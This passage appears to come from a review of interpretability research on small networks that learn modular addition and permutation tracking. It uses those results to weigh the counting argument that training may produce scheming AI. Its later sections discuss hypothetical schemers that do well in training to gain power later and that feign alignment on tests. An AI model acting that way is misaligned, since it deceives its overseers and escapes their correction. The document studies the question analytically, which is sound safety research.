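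Networks that had already learned to add kept about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds. They also found that the weights needed for a given logit varied considerably between seeds, and they suspect that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others. If so, the choice of frequencies would slightly affect behaviour near the critical size.

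### How much depends on the kind and strength of the decay

According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of the weight decay affects how fast a network changes but not which circuit it ends up with. Nanda and colleagues' results for modulus 53 seem to contradict this, since their networks never generalised at the usual weight decay of 1 but did at 5. The table for 53 is small and so easy to memorise, and Nanda and colleagues suggest that the networks therefore needed stronger weight decay to learn the general method. The runs with weaker decay may instead have been too short, since they lasted 40,000 passes and Varma and colleagues saw some networks take millions to generalise.

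With the modulus 113, Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the table, after a delay at 30–50%, and not within 40,000 passes at 10% or 20%. Length of training probably also explains the failure at 20%, since 20% is more than 2,500 examples, above the range in which Varma and colleagues' networks often generalised in the end. Two networks trained on this much data could thus differ on new inputs because one trained for longer.

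The kind of penalty also matters, because a solution with a low penalty under one measure can have a high penalty under another. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, none of the networks generalised. With dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, the networks generalised for all three seeds at two of the three rates tried. They speculate that weight decay and dropout both encourage a network to spread its computation over many units, as the wave method does, while an L1 penalty encourages it to use few.

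Varma and colleagues regard the reliance on weight decay as the biggest limitation of their explanation, since Power and colleagues had seen delayed generalisation without it. Varma's group suspects that training without weight decay also tends towards efficient circuits, but more weakly. If so, weight decay would speed up a change that could happen anyway.

### Why the cheap solution uses waves

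Circuit efficiency explains why a general method can beat a memorised table, but not why the general method consists of sines and cosines. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues proved a result about this in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), using the margin a network achieves for a given weight size, which is a precise quantity closely related to efficiency. The margin of an input pair is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest wrong logit, and the margin of a network is its smallest margin over all pairs. A maximum-margin network has the largest margin possible for weights of a fixed total size. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the networks that minimise the training loss approach this maximum.

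Their network has one hidden layer, no constants added to its units, and units that square their input instead of using ReLU. A unit adds

$$(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$$

to the logit for $c$, where $u_a$, $v_b$ and $w_c$ are its weights for the two inputs and the candidate answer. The training set is the entire table for a prime modulus $p$, and the layer has at least $4(p-1)$ units. The total size of the weights is

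$$\lVert\theta\rVert_{2,3} = \Big(\sum_i \lVert\omega_i\rVert^3\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $\omega_i$ contains all the weights of unit $i$. This differs from ordinary weight decay, which adds squares instead of cubes.

Under these conditions, every active unit in a maximum-margin network has a single frequency. The unit's weights are waves in $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the phase of the output wave is the sum of the phases of the two input waves. The simple neurons that McCracken and colleagues found in trained networks have the same form. By the same theorem, the network as a whole uses every frequency.

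#### Why one frequency per unit, and all of them together

The main step in the proof is a formula for how much one unit raises the correct answer above the average wrong answer, averaged over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{p-1} U_k V_k \overline{W_k}.$$

Here $U_k$, $V_k$ and $W_k$ are complex numbers that give the amount and phase of frequency $k$ in the weights $u$, $v$ and $w$, and the bar reverses the phase of $W_k$. Each term multiplies three amounts, so the sum is larger when a unit concentrates on one frequency. If a unit divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each amount is multiplied by $\sqrt{1/2}$, and each term shrinks to about 0.35 of its former size. The two terms together then give about 0.71 of what a single frequency would give.

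A network can use several frequencies in different units without losing total output for a given weight size, because a unit's output grows with the cube of its weights and the chosen measure of size also adds cubes. Using several frequencies also increases the margin, which depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer rather than the average one. For the modulus 59, adding all 29 cosines with equal weight gives the correct answer a score of 29 and every wrong answer exactly −0.5. With the three frequencies of the Pizza network Model A, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer 1.94. For the same total strength, the full set gives almost three times the margin.

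Morwani and colleagues trained networks that met their conditions, and the margins approached the theoretical maximum of $\sqrt{2/27}\,/\,(p^{1/2}(p-1))$. Nearly all of each unit's input weights lay at one frequency. With ReLU and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a unit's input weights. They also constructed a network that gets every entry in the table right without concentrating on particular frequencies. They attribute training's failure to arrive at this network to its smaller margin.

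#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem explains the waves better than the other features of trained networks. Transformers trained on the modulus 113 kept only three to five frequencies, while the theorem predicts all 56. The theorem does not cover those transformers, because they have an embedding table, attention and ReLU, and were trained on part of the addition table with substantial weight decay. It also doesn't settle the dispute about the Clock and the Pizza, because it fixes the sum of a unit's two input phases but not whether they are equal.

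The theorem's most important assumption here is that the network trains on the whole table. This leaves no unseen pairs to get wrong, so the theorem compares different ways of computing one function. The circuit efficiency account addresses whether a network trained on a few thousand pairs will complete the table correctly, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

A matching theorem for groups predicts that a wide enough network uses every irreducible representation except the trivial one. For $S_5$, the theorem requires at least 1,190 hidden units. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had only 128 and never learned the six-dimensional representation. In the wider networks that Morwani and colleagues trained on $S_5$, larger representations took up more of the hidden units, so the preference for small ones depends at least partly on the settings.

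### Learning while the training loss stays flat

A network's accuracy on new inputs can rise sharply while its training loss stays nearly flat. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 units, on 768 of the 961 pairs for the modulus 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, all 20 answered every training pair correctly and their training loss varied by less than 8%, while their accuracy on the other 193 pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

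The loss stayed near 1.5, equivalent to a probability of about 22% on the correct answer. A network can answer every example correctly without being confident, so its loss can settle at many levels. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also measured the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden units' activity that depends only on $a+b$. It rose from about 0.02 to about 0.115. In the maximum-margin network that Morwani and colleagues described, it is 0.4 rather than 1 because squaring the input also produces waves that do not depend on the sum.

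A new output layer, fitted to the hidden activity using only the training pairs and tested without being installed in the network, reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs by update 6,500 in every run. The network's own output layer took between 9,631 and 11,665 updates to reach the same accuracy. The hidden activity therefore contained enough information to answer most unseen pairs correctly thousands of updates before the network did.

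The training method was unusual in that each update moved the hidden weights by a fixed distance, however small the gradient, so the weights kept moving even when the loss was flat. The researchers chose the settings and the period in advance using other runs. In separate sets of ten runs, a stricter criterion held in nine runs for the modulus 23, in four for 31, and in none for 47, 61 or 101. The experiment shows that learning can continue while the loss is flat, but it doesn't establish that this is usual.

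The same researchers saw something similar in a one-layer transformer trained on 20% of the table for the modulus 113. In all ten runs, accuracy on unseen pairs reached at least 99.9%, and the training loss rose by a median of 33% while that accuracy was improving. The loss rose only when the overall scale of the logits shrank slowly during training, and it fell when the scale was fixed. These networks generalised within about 14,000 updates, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformers, trained on the same share of the table, had not generalised after 40,000 passes. The designs differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that the training method can also determine what a network outputs for unseen pairs at a given point in training.

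### Two ways for a language model to track a shuffle

Memorising and adding are an extreme contrast, because a memorising network has no method for new inputs. In language models trained to track a series of permutations, both of the competing solutions are methods that can be applied to new inputs. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, gave transformers sequences of up to 100 permutations of three or five objects and trained them to predict the order of the objects after every step. The task extends group multiplication in $S_5$ from one product to a long chain of them. They generated a million sequences for each group, $S_3$ and $S_5$, and set aside a tenth of them for analysis. Most of the models came from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Some had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights.

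Li and colleagues considered four methods that a transformer could use in theory:

- **Sequential.** The model applies the permutations one at a time, and each layer handles one step. A sequence of 100 would need about 100 layers.
- **Parallel.** The model finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. This is possible for three objects, where it is enough to count the odd permutations and keep a count modulo 3.
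- **Associative.** Each layer combines neighbouring blocks. With eight permutations, the first layer combines pairs, the second fours and the third all eight. Seven layers are enough for 100 permutations, because 2⁷ is 128.
- **Parity-associative.** The model first works out whether the result is even or odd, which takes only a few layers. This rules out half the possible results, 60 of the 120 for five objects. It then finds the rest of the answer by combining blocks.

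The models consistently learned one of the last two methods. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or parallel method, even for three objects, where the parallel method would have worked.

#### The evidence for two mechanisms

To trace the computation, the researchers ran a model on one sequence, changed the first permutation and ran it again. They copied the internal activity for the start of the sequence from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original answer returned. In both kinds of model, the stretch they had to copy to restore the answer grew exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the size of the blocks. In the parity-associative models, copying in a middle region restored everything about the answer except whether it was even or odd.

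Simple linear classifiers, trained to read the answer and its parity from each layer, also distinguished the two types of model. In parity-associative models, the parity was readable from early layers. For three objects, a classifier at about the second layer gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected from knowing only the parity. In associative models, the parity was readable only at the last layer, or not at all. The two kinds of evidence always gave the same classification of a model.

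The attention heads also differed. For three objects, the best "parity head" in a parity-associative model attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 3% for any head in an associative model. For five objects, the figures were 84% and 6%.

Li and colleagues caution that a model could show all these signs and still use a more complicated method. The final stage of the parity-associative method also varied between runs. For three objects, each model grouped the six orders into three pairs, each containing one even and one odd order, but different models chose different pairs. Similarly, models that share a method for modular addition can use different frequencies depending on the random seed.

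#### What decides between them

The type of model depends on its design, its starting weights and its earlier training. The table shows how the two mechanisms were distributed.

| Model and earlier training | Mechanism learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without earlier training on text | About half of each |
| Pythia, earlier training on text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, random starting weights | Mostly parity-associative |
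| Either family, first trained on artificial documents with topics | Associative in every case |
| Either family, first trained to predict parity | Parity-associative |

Model size made little difference. The models learned to predict the next symbol in artificial documents that contained only the six permutations of three objects, in proportions that depended on each document's topic. Training on documents of random symbols had no effect, so predicting the next symbol isn't enough without some structure to learn. Training on parity first also moved pretrained Pythia models away from the associative method, which they otherwise tended to use.

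Chance also affects which mechanism a model learns. Some runs with the same model and the same examples ended with different mechanisms only because the examples came in a different order.

### How the two mechanisms behave on longer sequences

Both kinds of model track short sequences perfectly but become unreliable on long enough ones. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%, separately for the full order and for its parity. The two lengths were equal in associative models, but in parity-associative models the parity stayed reliable for longer, so at some lengths the model still got the parity right but often chose the wrong order. Associative models generally handled longer sequences better.

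The clearest comparison comes from five GPT-2 runs in which the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages. After training on sequences of up to 25 permutations, all five models were perfect at that length, but only two could already handle sequences of 50 when the researchers moved on to them. Those two had learned the associative method, and the other three had learned the parity-associative one. Five runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Training in stages did not noticeably favour either method.

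To classify many models with less work, Li and colleagues looked at how accuracy after 10,000 training steps changed with sequence length instead of examining each model's internals. The counts in the table come from this classification, so they are not independent evidence that the mechanisms behave differently on long sequences. That evidence comes from the models whose internals the researchers examined directly.

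The two mechanisms differ somewhat even on the training data. Associative models tended to learn faster and reach a lower training loss. Parity-associative models learned in two stages, getting the parity right across the full 100 steps before they could predict the order. A model's errors early in training therefore often showed which mechanism it was developing. Many runs did not reach the lower loss, so the existence of a better solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

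In Nanda and colleagues' main runs, every network eventually switched from a memorised addition table to computing the sum, because weight decay favoured the smaller weights that this needed. Li and colleagues report no such switch away from the parity-associative shortcut during their 20 passes through the data, though they did not study whether much longer training would produce one. They also leave open whether language models use either mechanism to follow events described in ordinary text.

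## What the toy results lend to the counting argument

A network that memorises its training examples and a network that adds give the same answers on those examples and differ only on new inputs. Similarly, many different AI systems, much larger than these networks, could perform well in training, and according to the counting argument for scheming, most of them would do so to gain power later. The arithmetic results support the idea that training data doesn't determine a network's internal computation, but they give little reason to think that most of the systems that could perform well in training are schemers.

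### The argument in Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith uses the example of a system that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. The system could score well because its goal is to collect coins in that episode, to achieve something else that closely tracks collecting coins, or to get the reward itself. A system with any of these goals is a non-schemer, and each goal is fairly specific. A schemer has a goal that reaches beyond the episode, and it collects coins because doing well in training helps it gain the power to pursue that goal later. Almost any long-term goal would do, provided scheming is a good strategy.

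According to the "strict" counting argument, more of the systems that perform well are schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer unless we have some further reason to expect otherwise. Carlsmith does not rely on this version, because it treats every system as equally likely. Training may favor some systems over others, just as someone who prefers Mexican food will probably eat at a Mexican restaurant even in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways to end up a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith calls this version unprincipled and informal, but thinks that a fairly large portion of the case for expecting schemers depends on some form of counting.

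A count of possible goals also may not reflect how strongly training selects among them. Suppose there were $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each weight update could at least halve the remaining possibilities. Then 100 updates would be enough to overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may contain more than a million updates.

### The same argument applied to overfitting

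In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope respond with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430,096,561}$ functions fit all the examples, and almost none of them gets even half of the other sums right. By this counting, the network should have failed on new sums, but it generalised.

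The same situation arises on a smaller scale in Nanda and colleagues' main network, which was trained on addition modulo 113. More than $10^{18,000}$ tables fit its training examples, and narrowing them down to the correct one would take about 61,000 halvings. The network learned to add in fewer than 40,000 updates, so one halving per update would not have been enough. The most likely explanation is that training never starts from anything like an even spread over all possible tables.

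Belrose and Pope also write that networks almost always learn patterns that carry over to new data. But in the arithmetic experiments, some networks fit their examples long before they can handle unseen pairs, and others never learn to. Counting doesn't explain these failures either, because wrong tables vastly outnumber the right one whether a network trains on 1,000 examples or 4,000. Varma and colleagues attributed the difference to which solution needs smaller weights.

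Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments wrongly use the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope apply the same criticism to the hazy version and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

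In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett agreed that both versions are weak but thought that 0.1% was far too confident. Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about how networks learn could reasonably have taken overfitting seriously. On this view, the fact that networks generalise tells us little about schemers unless we can name the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but Carlsmith worries that it might favour schemers.

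### Counting functions and counting algorithms

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agreed with Belrose and Pope that counting functions, meaning complete lists of which output goes with which input, proves nothing. But he objected that a sound counting argument has to count algorithms instead, including all the different ways of writing each one down.

For example, suppose a computer reads a string of ten random bits and ignores everything after the program ends. A program that needs only three bits leaves seven free, so it takes up 128 of the 1,024 possible strings. A program that needs seven bits takes up eight. The shorter program is 16 times as likely, even though each is one program that computes one function.

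For modular addition, a count of functions favours memorising, while a count of algorithms favours adding. Storing the answers to Nanda and colleagues' roughly 3,830 training examples takes about 26,000 bits, and a rule for adding takes far fewer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similar contrast between a memorising network, which can use unrelated weights for each pair, and a network that learns the rule, which has to reuse one structure for every pair. Length in bits does not apply directly to real networks, but Varma and colleagues found a similar pattern in weight size, which grew with the number of examples only for the memorising networks.

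In a later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two sides of one argument, and that the comparison between scheming and overfitting may fail. A memorising network needs extra weights for each new example. A capable schemer would not, because it could work out the right behaviour for every example from its plan to look good in training, whatever its final goal, so a larger training set would do nothing to rule schemers out. This reply assumes a system that can plan in this way, and Byrnes is unsure whether that is a good way to think about current language models.

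The participants in this exchange were partly arguing about different things. Belrose had understood both Hubinger and Carlsmith to be counting functions, but Hubinger denied ever doing so. Carlsmith writes about goals and "individual models", and adds that "count" is a loose stand-in for a measure, meaning a way of assigning sizes to sets that may be infinite. Belrose also denied that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a network runs. The work on comparing networks gives this objection some support. The four networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on addition count as one, two or four algorithms depending on the standard, though we can count algorithms once we fix a standard.

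Hubinger's reply makes the Clock and the Pizza relevant to scheming. The networks that Zhong and colleagues kept all give the same 3,481 answers, so they count as one function but can count as several algorithms. Counting algorithms doesn't automatically favour schemers, though. Having many ways to add increases the total weight of adding relative to memorising, just as having many ways to be honest would increase the total weight of honest systems.

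### Four premises

To get from the training data to the conclusion that schemers are likely, the argument needs four premises:

1. Several internal computations fit the training data.
2. The architecture and the training procedure do not single one of them out.
3. The remaining computations differ in what the system would do or pursue in situations that training did not cover.
4. Schemers hold much of the probability among them.

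### Several computations fit the data

The arithmetic results strongly support this premise. Networks trained on rearrangements of five objects learned different sets of representations, and no renaming turns one set into another. A network can fit the same training examples either by memorising them or by learning to add. Even if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm, the networks still use different frequencies.

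But this premise is also the least disputed. Belrose and Pope, who criticize the counting argument, describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and many had weights close to those that ordinary training finds. So critics of the counting argument already accept that undesirable solutions exist, but deny that training is likely to reach them.

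### What the designers control

The Clock and Pizza results are a weaker example of underdetermination than they first appear, because much of the difference between the learned algorithms comes from settings the experimenter chooses, such as the attention rate. If designers can decide which computation a network learns, the training process as a whole may determine the computation even though the training examples alone do not.

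*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) studies one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. It reports that the position of layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network, strongly affects grokking and changes the network's inductive bias. Inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learning process favour one solution over another.

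*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) multiplied the starting weights by different factors, keeping the data, architecture and regularisation fixed, and measured the delay between fitting the training data and doing well on the test data. For modular addition, this delay, known as grokking, set in at a factor of about 0.4. With smaller starting weights, training and test performance improved together. The change between the two patterns was smooth.

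A defender of the counting argument has two replies. First, chance still affects what a network learns when the settings are fixed, as it did for Wu and colleagues' networks and for the GPT-2 models that learned to track permutations. Second, designers can use a setting only if they know what it selects for. Researchers learned what the attention rate does by examining the internals of trained networks and checking them on every input. As *Scheming AIs* emphasises, a schemer would pretend to be aligned on tests designed to reveal its motives, so designers might not notice that a setting had the wrong effect.

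These replies show that control over the settings does not guarantee a particular solution, but the same experiments show that small interventions can work. Jeong and colleagues steered networks to a less common representation by biasing the starting embedding, and Li and colleagues steered models to one permutation-tracking method by first training them on a different task. Neither team had to search through the possible solutions one by one, but both knew which solution they wanted and how to recognise it.

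### Path dependence

Whether training consistently produces one computation depends partly on path dependence, which Hubinger and Hebbar (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. When path dependence is high, parts of the model that form early last until the end of training, and small early changes can have large effects. When it is low, training reaches much the same result by any route, often because later circuits replace earlier ones.

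Hubinger and Hebbar suspect that several such properties go together, but say they have no proof. Carlsmith prefers to separate three questions: whether a new random start would change the result, whether slightly different settings would, and whether it matters that training has to build a network step by step. For the arithmetic networks, the answer to each question is different.

A new random start usually changes which frequencies a network learns but often leaves the general method alone. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, numerical details changed whether individual runs succeeded but left the average success rate about the same. Even for modulus 10, where every seed generalised, the jump in test accuracy came anywhere from about pass 320 to pass 760. This counts as path dependence if the aim is to predict a single run, but not if only the average matters.

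Slightly different settings can matter a great deal near a border, such as the one between Pizza-like and Clock-like scores, and little elsewhere.

The best evidence that the order of training matters comes from Varma and colleagues' experiments on shrinking the training set. Networks that had already learned to add needed far fewer examples to keep a given test accuracy than randomly initialized networks needed to reach it. Since the final data and the training method were the same, the difference must come from the networks' earlier training.

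Carlsmith also discusses a proposal by Chris Mingard and collaborators that training behaves roughly as if it drew random sets of starting weights until one performed well enough, so the path training takes doesn't matter. If "well enough" means only answering the training examples correctly, this can't fully explain how networks learn modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' network met that condition early in training, and its computation kept changing long afterwards.

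Hubinger has cited grokking as evidence for low path dependence, because the networks end up with the same algorithm after a messy start. Carlsmith replies that the order in which training builds things could still influence which algorithm they end up with. Results from the arithmetic networks support both points. Weight decay erases the memorised answers, so an early check would have found a memorising network and given a misleading picture of the final one. Checking the frequencies early would have been more accurate, because those that win the early competition usually remain.

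*Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* uses the same results to show that the general algorithm grows alongside the memorised answers during training. This corrects a common picture in which a network first settles on memorising and later stumbles across a path to the general algorithm. The post suggests that the correction has implications for alignment research. If the common picture is wrong, a system's behaviour at a given point in training may not reveal which computation will later take over.

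A 2025 conference talk, *Same features, different encodings*, tests path dependence directly by comparing grokking with steady learning on modular addition, images of handwritten digits, and the recognition of phases in a simple model of a magnet. The networks learned the same features by both routes but encoded them differently. This suggests that the features a network learns depend little on the training path, while the way it encodes them depends on it more.

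For scheming, the relevant question is which of these a goal resembles. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters and considers scheming more likely if it does, because a schemer-like goal could arise early and then persist. According to Hubinger and Hebbar, high path dependence would also help developers, who could check a model's goals midway through training, when the model is less capable, with more confidence that the result would still hold at the end. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the arithmetic results to argue for or against scheming itself.

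### What happens in new situations

The Clock and Pizza algorithms do not support the premise that the remaining computations behave differently in new situations. The networks compared answer every pair in the table correctly, and the task has no other inputs. The same is true of networks that use any of the many possible frequency sets, most of which are relabelled copies of one another, so a critic can fairly call this variety harmless.

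The evidence comes from cases in which training covers only part of the task. Networks that memorise their training pairs fail on unseen ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the models that used parity as a shortcut matched the others on short sequences and fell behind only on longer ones. This is the closest match to the worry about scheming, because a difference between models that didn't affect any answer in one range of lengths changed the answers in another.

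There are similar results for language models. *Scheming AIs* cites McCoy and colleagues, who trained several copies of BERT, an early Google language model, on the same data and found that they sometimes generalised very differently. *Speculation on Path-Dependance in Large Language Models* cites another study suggesting that models trained on the same data can adopt different strategies for new data depending on their starting weights.

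The comparison with scheming is limited because the parity models and the memorising networks failed by making mistakes, whereas a schemer would competently pursue a different goal in the new situation. The parity models also tended to have a higher training loss, so the training data did distinguish the two methods to some extent, but the strict counting argument assumes that schemers and non-schemers score equally well.

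An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), raised by a critic in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, comes closer to showing a difference in goals. They trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. The experiment supports the premise, because "go right" and "get the coin" fitted the same training levels but led to different behaviour elsewhere. It also supports the critics, because the system learned the intended rule from the mixed levels even though countless stranger rules would have fitted them equally well.

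### From numbers to probabilities

The toy results give the least support to the last premise, that schemers hold much of the probability. In modular addition, we can compare the number of solutions with how often training finds them, and the two are very different.

If the frequencies in a network for the modulus 113 were chosen at random, with every possible set equally likely, the network would typically use about 28 of the 56 possible frequencies. The chance of it using five or fewer would be about one in 17 billion. All nine transformers that Nanda, Chughtai and their colleagues trained from different seeds used between three and five. Training therefore favours small sets so strongly that the number of large ones is almost irrelevant.

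If we instead assume that every number of frequencies from 1 to 56 is equally likely, the chance of five or fewer is about 9%. We can't tell from the task which of the two assumptions is neutral. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes this point with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a line drawn at random across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. The post argues that we can't estimate the goals of future systems by counting until we know more about the process that produces them.

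One commenter on the post answered that almost any reasonable way of dividing up the possibilities would leave friendly goals with a tiny share. The author replied that this is itself a counting argument, and pointed out that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce a creature without legs, but evolution produces legs quite reliably. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, though less the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

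Carlsmith largely agrees that numbers are not probabilities, so this criticism mainly affects the strict argument. The hazy argument requires only that schemers are not strongly disfavoured. The arithmetic results bear on this only by analogy. If weight decay also favours circuits with smaller weights in larger systems, any extra machinery required for scheming would put a schemer at a disadvantage.

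Carlsmith tries to estimate the size of such effects. Schemers can have simpler goals, since training has so many to choose from. But any capable model would already have concepts such as honesty and reward, so the saving would come only from making one concept rather than another its goal. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, the saving would be at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. Schemers also have to reason about when to behave well and when to act on their real goal, and Carlsmith guesses that this takes substantially more resources than the simpler goal saves. The estimate is speculative, but it addresses the question that matters for this premise, which is how many resources each kind of system requires.

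### A shared method with arbitrary contents

Weak universality is the most suggestive parallel for the counting argument. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks shared one general method but used different representations in it, depending on the random seed. A defender of the argument can think of advanced AI systems in the same way, as sharing an ability to plan but having goals that vary by chance. If those goals are as arbitrary as the frequencies a modular addition network learns, and most possible goals would lead to scheming, then most systems would be schemers.

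The parallel depends on why the frequencies are arbitrary. Relabelling the numbers leaves the task unchanged, so all the relabelled copies of a frequency set are equally likely in advance. The principle of indifference gives the right answer here because the task has this exact symmetry.

Without such a symmetry, the outcomes need not be equally likely, and networks trained on the five-object group learned some representations far more often than others. Goals seem more like these representations than like frequencies. If a system trains on collecting gold coins, nothing makes the goal of collecting coins interchangeable with that of producing as much hydrogen as possible. Carlsmith uses the hydrogen example to question the idea that training would pick whatever long-term goal is simplest, even one unrelated to the training.

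Belrose and Pope also object that the counting argument relies on the idea of a "goal slot" whose contents training could change without touching the rest of the system. They doubt that training would produce such a slot, because a system that works with any goal has to keep information that its actual goal doesn't need. The arithmetic networks have no slot for the frequency, because the same frequency has to appear in the embeddings, the hidden units and the output weights, and changing it in only one place would break the computation. So the networks are evidence that the contents can vary by chance, but not that they are separate from the method.

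A defender can reply that the argument doesn't require a goal to be stored in a separate part of the network. A goal could be spread across the whole network and still vary between training runs, as the frequencies do. That reply is reasonable, but the defender still has to show that the variation includes many schemers.

### If every network had learned the same computation

The weakest point of the comparison is that a network that adds two numbers has nothing like a goal. It does not plan, has no information about its own training, and could gain nothing by giving a wrong answer. Carlsmith's account of scheming requires a system that understands its situation, has goals beyond the current episode, and performs well in training to gain power. Arithmetic networks can't have any of these properties, so results about them can't measure how likely schemers are.

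This also means that the counting argument would have survived if every arithmetic network had learned the same computation. Modular addition has an exact rule and only a few thousand inputs, all of which can be included in training. A task like that might well have a single most efficient solution. A large model has far more room for alternatives, and it learns from text and human ratings that don't specify what it should do in every situation. Convergence in small networks would therefore have been weak evidence about large ones, just as the differences between small networks are.

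Repeated training runs of larger models would be more informative. In a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a researcher recommends models from Stanford, which trained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium five times each from different seeds and released 600 checkpoints. Researchers could compare the models' abilities halfway through training and at the end to see whether early differences last. These models are too simple to scheme, but the comparison would show whether systems trained on ordinary text also vary between seeds, as arithmetic networks do.
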